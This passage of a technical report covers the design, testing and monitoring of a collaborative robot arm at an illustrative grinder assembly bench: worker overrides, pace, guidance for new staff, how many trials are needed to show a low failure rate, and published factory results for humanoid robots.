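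At the grinder bench, a useful explanation of a change would give the new rule: "From today, the handle comes before the guard. Press the pedal twice to get the guard first." A worker who reads this knows what to expect, which can shorten relearning. It can't replace relearning, because the worker will probably still reach for the guard a few times out of habit.

The arm also has to announce changes in its behaviour that seem to require no response from the worker. The agent in *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) sends instructions only when the person needs to adapt, and otherwise adjusts its own behaviour. The study's 32 volunteers found the instructions reasonable and consistent in nearly 75% of scenarios. On a factory floor, such a policy could leave workers unaware that the robot had changed its behaviour.

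### Pace and autonomy

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to take into account the principle of avoiding a machine-determined work rate, and experimental evidence supports letting the worker lead. In *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload* (van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues, 2023), 20 people each worked with a two-armed cobot to fill boards with coloured tiles. Either the person chose where to place the next tile and the robot matched it, or the robot chose and the person matched it. When the robot led, it either worked one tile ahead or waited for the person to finish each tile. Its arms moved at the same speed throughout.

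| Who led | Time per tile | Workload compared with the fast-paced robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.8 s | Lower mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration |
| Fast-paced robot | 7.5 s | – |
| Slow-paced robot | 8.5 s | Lower mental demand and time pressure |

Giving the person the lead reduced workload without slowing the work, while slowing the robot reduced workload less and made the work take longer. Leading may have helped because people could ignore the robot, rather than because they were free to choose. People who followed had to watch which tile it placed. For the grinder bench, not having to watch the arm would be a benefit in itself. The time saved per tile didn't increase output in the experiment, because each board had a fixed time of 90 seconds.

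Leading an automated guided vehicle may make workers less accurate. Hosseini, Le Blanc and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of working with an automated guided vehicle on boredom*, cite an experiment by Pasparakis and colleagues in which warehouse workers were more productive when they led the vehicle but more accurate when they followed it. In their own study, 352 logistics students picked either 77 or 231 products. The higher workload reduced both boredom and performance among those who walked behind the vehicle, but made no significant difference to either among those who walked in front.

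A robot can be too slow or too fast for the person working with it. In *Socially interactive industrial robots*, the robot needed about 50 seconds for its part of an assembly at the highest speed that safety rules allowed, and the worker needed about half that. The researchers expected the wait to bore and frustrate the worker. The 25 participants in *Relationship between acceptance of collaborative robots and stress* (2024) felt more productive with a faster robot but reported a higher workload. Keeping the disc nearby until the worker calls for it avoids both problems.

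### Design choices and their cost in output

The figures below are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that the arm takes 3 seconds to come in or go back and that building a grinder without it takes 2 minutes longer.

| Choice | What happens at the bench | Cost in output |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate override | A foot switch sends the approaching arm back, and it stays there until the worker calls it | 6 seconds per unnecessary press |
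| "I have not finished" | The system treats the guard as unfinished until the worker calls for the disc | 6 seconds per mistaken press; a correct press can prevent a 20-second interruption |
| Fixed behaviour for new staff | The arm comes only when the worker calls after finishing, always by the same route | 5 seconds per grinder, or about 2% of a shift |
| Practice without assistance | The worker builds one grinder a week with a clamp and no arm or screen | 2 minutes a week |
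| Notice of updates | The team sees the new behaviour before the first shift with it | 5 minutes per worker per update, or roughly one grinder |

One foot switch can serve as both the override and the correction while the arm is approaching, so a worker with full hands doesn't have to choose between them. While the arm is holding the housing, the same switch must stop any movement without opening the gripper, or the housing could fall. The bench also needs a separate emergency stop. People trusted a robot more when it asked before coming closer, but the override is worth having even if it doesn't increase trust.

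A worker's correction has to override the camera system's label until the step is over. Otherwise, the next few frames could produce the label "finished" again and bring the arm straight back. The system also shouldn't learn from each press immediately, because an accidental press would teach it a wrong label and its behaviour could change in the middle of a shift. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) propose that quality inspectors confirm or override AI labels and that a timeline show when they did so. Their position paper reports no experiment, but the idea would suit the bench if the timeline covered the whole line and left out workers' names.

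Fixed behaviour means that the same request always produces the same movement. The order of parts isn't fixed, so the worker can still choose between valid sequences. The 2% loss is temporary, because a worker can switch to early calling after learning how the arm behaves.

Practice is harder to justify by output alone. Suppose the arm is out of service for one shift in 50. Practising in every shift would take 100 minutes over those 50 shifts, so it would have to save 75 seconds on each of the 80 grinders built without the arm to make up the time. Weekly practice would take 20 minutes and have to save only 15 seconds per grinder, which is much more plausible. Bainbridge's suggestion of practice in every shift makes more sense where a slow takeover could cause an accident.

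An update notice should describe how the system's behaviour will change rather than list version numbers. Even a more accurate camera system can surprise workers if it makes new mistakes in situations where they had learned to trust it. Combining updates into one release a month means workers have to relearn the system less often, but it delays improvements, so urgent safety fixes shouldn't wait for the monthly release. If an update saves 1 second per grinder, holding it back for ten shifts loses about 13 minutes.

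### Step-by-step guidance for new workers

Practice without assistance may seem the wrong priority for beginners. A new worker has no skill to lose yet, and could build correct grinders on the first day if a screen showed every step. On this view, guidance helps the least skilled workers most, and withholding it so that they learn reduces output and causes them needless stress.

In a simulated window assembly, 25 people made fewer errors and reported a lower mental workload with an assistive system than without one. The piston system by Delphin and colleagues also guided people with no assembly experience. Neither result shows that beginners gain more than experts. In the Siemens inspection task, heatmaps helped experienced workers slightly more than untrained people, which suggests otherwise, but the comparison is indirect because a heatmap does not give instructions.

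It is also unclear what happens when the guidance stops. Bainbridge argued that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking and react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves. She also speculated that people might learn little from a display so clear that they don't need to think about it. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

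How much guidance workers get should depend on how long they will stay. Someone hired for two weeks can reasonably have full guidance throughout. For a permanent employee, the screen could show every step at first, then only on request, and eventually only when the system detects a mistake. Workers should move to the next stage when they can build several grinders correctly without help, not after a set number of days. The system should keep checking for everyone that the guard is the right way round, because a mistake there could injure whoever uses the grinder.

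## Testing the whole workstation before and after it goes live

The grinder bench can fail even when its camera system, control program and screen have each passed their own tests. Suppose a worker has driven two of the guard's three screws, drops the third, puts the screwdriver in its holder and bends down to look for the screw. The camera system detects the screwdriver in the holder but not the search, and outputs "finished with the guard". The arm brings in the disc, and the screen shows "Bringing the disc: you have finished the guard."

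A worker who checks the guard will send the arm back and lose about 20 seconds, but one who believes the message may fit the disc, in which case the grinder leaves the bench with a screw missing.

The designer wrongly assumed that a worker who puts the screwdriver away has finished. Testing the parts separately would not expose this mistake, because nothing malfunctioned and the message showed the real reason for the movement.

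Ordinary faults add up as well. If four parts of the system each work in 99% of handovers and fail independently, all four work in 0.99⁴, or 96%, of handovers, and about three in a shift of 80 go wrong. Real faults often share a cause, though. A sleeve hanging over the guard can make the action label wrong and also hide a missing screw from the camera that should catch it.

The designer could have the system check for all three screws before the arm moves. A simpler change is to limit the message to what the system detected: "Bringing the disc because your screwdriver is in its holder." A worker still holding the third screw would immediately see why the arm had come too early.

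### Five stages of testing

The team can find such problems in stages, starting with tests where the arm can't disturb anyone. The limits below come from the bench's illustrative requirements.

| Stage | What the team measures | What stops the rollout | How the dropped screw shows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data from unseen workers | Wrong, missed and late labels for each worker | Over 2 early arrivals or 8 unnecessary waits per 80 handovers, or twice that for any one worker | Only if someone in the recordings dropped a screw |
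| Silent running | The same errors in live work, and the messages the screen would have shown | The same limits, or a message whose cause differs from the log | The label changes long before the worker calls for the disc |
| Staged errors and recoveries | How the arm responds and what the worker does next | A failed safety stop, or a worker who accepts a faulty grinder because of a message | The arm comes in while the worker is looking for the screw |
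| Limited live use | Early arrivals, time per grinder, faults found at inspection | Over 2 early arrivals per shift on average, no time saved, or a fault caused by a message | The worker sends the arm back, or an inspector finds two screws |
| Continued monitoring | Corrections per week and results of a daily check | A clear rise in corrections or a failed check | Workers send the arm back more often |

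When testing with recorded data, the team should run the complete software, including the control program and the messages, not only the recognition model. The recordings must show workers who were not in the model's training data. Marking when a camera's view was blocked, as Wen and colleagues did for each of their five views, helps the team decide whether to move the camera or retrain the model.

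During silent running, the system labels live work but controls nothing. The worker presses the pedal to call for the disc after finishing the guard, so the team can compare each press with the label for almost no extra work. If the label changed to "finished" well before the press, the arm would probably have come in early. Some workers press late, so someone has to check a sample on video. This stage can reveal problems that don't appear in the recordings, such as sunlight on the housing or a slow network at shift change. It can't show how people react to an arm that acts on the labels.

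The staged errors can cover the six types of anomaly that Wen and colleagues identify in the IMPACT recordings: timing, position, handling, wrong part, wrong tool and procedure. Because these tests can bring the arm in at a bad moment, it should move slowly and carry a foam disc, with the scanner and force limits working normally. People told to make a mistake may act it out unnaturally, so the team can instead warn participants that some parts are faulty and then hide a few damaged screws in the tray. An inspector must remove every grinder built in these tests.

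Limited live use means running one bench with volunteers for a few weeks and giving every guard an extra inspection. Engineers should intervene only for safety, because their help can hide how badly a system works. In the piston study by Delphin and colleagues, interruptions such as clarifications, corrections and manual advances averaged nearly one for every two stages of the job. That rate is acceptable in a laboratory, but a production bench that needed so much help would not be ready.

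The stopping rule should also allow for chance. If a bench averages one early arrival per shift, about one shift in 12 will have three or more. The team could therefore apply the limit of two to a weekly average and stop immediately only after five early arrivals in one shift or after any failure of a safety function.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the team wants to show that a particular failure, such as a false message that leads to a faulty grinder, happens in fewer than 1% of handovers. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n handovers without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. The team needs enough handovers to bring that chance down to 5%:

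0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore takes 299 handovers without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the rate gives a quick approximation. For the bench's limit of two early arrivals in 80 handovers, or 2.5%, the exact number is 119.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A bench that fails on average once in 1,000 handovers has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. If the team allows one failure, it needs 473 handovers for the same confidence, but this bench passes 92% of the time. The team has to choose the rule before the test, because otherwise it could keep extending the test after each failure until the numbers looked acceptable.

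One worker could complete 299 handovers in less than four shifts, but the result would mean little because one person's handovers are not independent evidence. Suppose the system fails in 10% of handovers for one worker in ten, perhaps because of how that worker holds the screwdriver, and never fails for the others. The overall failure rate is then 1%.

| Test | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
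| 299 workers, one handover each | 5% |
| 20 workers, 15 handovers each | 19% |
| 20 workers, unlimited handovers | 12% |
| One worker, 299 handovers | 90% |

With 20 workers, the chance of missing the problem can't fall below 12%, because that is the chance of choosing nobody who has it. The team would need at least 29 workers to get below 5%. The same caution applies to training and test data. Wen and colleagues labelled 1,498 segments as recovery from a mistake, five times as many as 299, but those segments come from only 13 people.

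A small factory may not have 29 assemblers. If only 12 people use the bench, the team can test the workstation with all 12 and limit its claim to them. It must then repeat the test with each new worker.

The team needs to stage rare actions because waiting for them takes too long. If workers remove a wrongly fitted guard from one grinder in 200, the team would need about 59,800 grinders to see 299 such corrections. At 80 grinders per shift, that is almost 750 shifts, or three years of single-shift work. Twenty people could stage 15 corrections each in a few days. But staged tests measure only how often the system fails when a correction happens. To estimate failures per shift, the team has to multiply that rate by the number of corrections per shift observed during silent running.

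Running 299 trials for every possible mistake isn't practical. The team could reserve that number for mistakes that can send out a faulty grinder. For mistakes that only waste time, it could accept 59 trials without a failure, which would show a failure rate below 5%. Neither number is nearly enough to certify a safety function.

### What changes after the bench goes live

A passed test applies only to the people, product, lighting and software involved in it. For example, a bench tested in June may get low sun across the housing in December. Pereira and colleagues note that researchers have mostly validated worker monitoring under controlled conditions, without systematically testing it under the changing light, blocked views and unpredictable movement of real floors.

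New staff can start with the fixed behaviour, in which the arm comes only when called, while the system runs silently and compares its labels with their pedal presses. When a new grinder model is introduced, the bench should return to the recorded-data stage, because recognition can get much worse on an unfamiliar product.

To test a software update, the team can replay stored recordings through the old and new versions and examine every handover where the two versions disagree. This is much quicker than checking the whole set again, but it misses mistakes that both versions make. The team should also repeat the staged errors, which the recordings may not contain. Recordings kept for this purpose need the workers' agreement and an expiry date.

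Slow changes are harder to notice. Suppose workers correct the system an average of four times per shift, or 20 times in a five-shift week. If corrections vary randomly around that average, an alarm set at 31 corrections per week would go off falsely about once in 74 weeks. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would detect it in the first week more than nine times out of ten. An alarm based on a single shift would either be much less sensitive or give false alarms more often.

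A low count of corrections may mean that workers have stopped correcting the system, so a daily check that doesn't depend on them is useful. At the start of each shift, someone puts a grinder with a backwards guard on the bench and confirms that the screen reports the error, then confirms that it reports a correctly assembled grinder as correct. This takes a minute and can reveal a dirty lens or a camera that someone has knocked, but not that the model misclassifies a new worker's movements.

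If the alarm sounds or the check fails, the bench should switch back to the pedal so production can continue while the team looks for the cause. The team should practise this switch before the launch.

To investigate the dropped screw a week later, someone would need more than the label and the arm's command. The event log should also contain:

- the label's confidence and the signals behind it, such as "screwdriver in holder"
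- the rule that turned the label into a movement
- the exact message, and when it appeared and disappeared
- any press of the pedal, button or foot switch
- whether something blocked the camera's view
- the versions of the model, control program and messages

These entries let an investigator see that the holder signal was correct and the label was wrong. All the devices need synchronised clocks, because if the camera's clock is one second ahead of the controller's, the log may show the arm moving before the label that caused the movement. The log still doesn't have to include names, and the agreed limits on access and storage still apply.

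### How far practice has come

There is little published evidence for complete systems. Pereira and colleagues found no validated system that links task changes, worker feedback and live sensing of workers' condition. They drew their 39 core papers from a search of five databases for peer-reviewed work in English from 2018 to 2026, and relied mainly on existing reviews.

None of the closest systems used live data about workers to adjust their work. One platform combined physiological and production data, but only for managers to analyse afterwards. A process controller adjusted the workflow live and let people override it, but it used data only on machines and workpieces. One study reassigned risky tasks to cobots and reduced ergonomic stress by 13%, but it used recorded video of one operator and produced a fixed redesign.

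Pereira and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. Researchers who study sensing and those who study production planning work in separate fields. Sensor estimates are noisy and vary from person to person, while planning software requires definite inputs. And a full test needs access to a factory, a range of equipment and many participants.

The search left out company systems and reports without peer review, so it could have missed a working system. It also required a term such as "fatigue" or "worker state" together with one such as "scheduling" or "task allocation". A paper about a cobot that recognises tightening and waits could easily have used neither kind of term. The finding is therefore a good reason to doubt a supplier who offers to reschedule work according to fatigue. It is weaker evidence about the grinder bench, which needs no estimate of the worker's condition.

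The broadest assessment of robots controlled by large learned models is *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, by Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal. They turned the demands of industrial users into 149 criteria under 11 headings. They then used a language model, GPT-5.1, to judge 324 robot models from their papers, one criterion at a time, for a total of 48,276 decisions. The best model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 criteria, or 12%. The table shows six of the headings.

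| Heading | Models that meet at least one criterion | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability and flexibility | 75.6% | 8.9% |
| Benchmarking and evaluation | 75.3% | 9.9% |
| Explainability and trust | 21.9% | 1.7% |
| Interaction and collaboration with people | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Real-time performance | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Safety and compliance | 3.4% | 0.3% |

The best model for explainability, GraphCoT-VLA, met 21% of the criteria. The overall result is even weaker than it looks because, going by the published scores, about four-fifths of what the models achieved in explainability came from a single criterion, "Performance Benchmarking & OOD Feedback". OOD (out-of-distribution) refers to situations unlike the training data. Such feedback is useful, but it doesn't tell a worker why an arm has stopped.

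Kube and colleagues call their scores a cautious lower bound because GPT-5.1 missed 22.6% of the criteria that an expert considered met in three of the papers. But GPT-5.1 also accepted some criteria that the expert rejected. In total, the expert counted 31 criteria as met and GPT-5.1 counted 32, so the comparison is no reason to think the scores are too low.

A bigger limitation is that the assessment measures what researchers wrote in their papers. A paper on a robot model has little reason to describe a safety scanner that another company would supply, so low safety scores don't show that a finished station would be unsafe, only that a factory can't rely on the model's paper for evidence of safety. The assessment also doesn't cover models released since the spring of 2026.

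Companies have published some factory results, mostly for humanoid robots and mostly as totals. Figure ran its robots for 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they loaded sheet metal for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and 90,000 loaded parts. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that the pilot used two robots.

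Figure aimed for a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and no human interventions, but it did not publish the rates it achieved. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts are about 30,000 cycles, so even a robot that placed parts correctly in 99% of cycles would have failed in about 300. Figure does report that the forearm was the most common hardware failure, which is more useful to another factory than the number of cars.

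*Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites a regulatory filing in which Agility Robotics reports that its humanoid Digit moved about 25,000 boxes at the supplier Schaeffler's sites with roughly 98% operational accuracy. If that figure is the share of boxes handled correctly, Digit mishandled about 500. Sellers points out that this deployment and others like it each cover one task in one controlled area.

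Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that a G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks at an electronics manufacturer in eight hours without an error. If the tasks were independent, this would show an error rate below about 0.13% with 95% confidence. But they all come from one trial on one day, so they may not be independent, and the company chose which trial to publicise. In the same article, the sewing-robot company Aitu reports 97% success at separating pieces of fabric, for one product category and one type of fabric. Aitu's general manager says that the robots still can't run a whole production flow without people.

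These figures cover loading parts, moving boxes, electronics work and handling fabric, but none measures whether a robot recognised what a worker was doing or correctly explained its own behaviour. A factory that ran the grinder bench silently for a month could publish its counts of wrong labels and false messages without naming workers. Other factories would learn more from those counts than from another total of parts moved.
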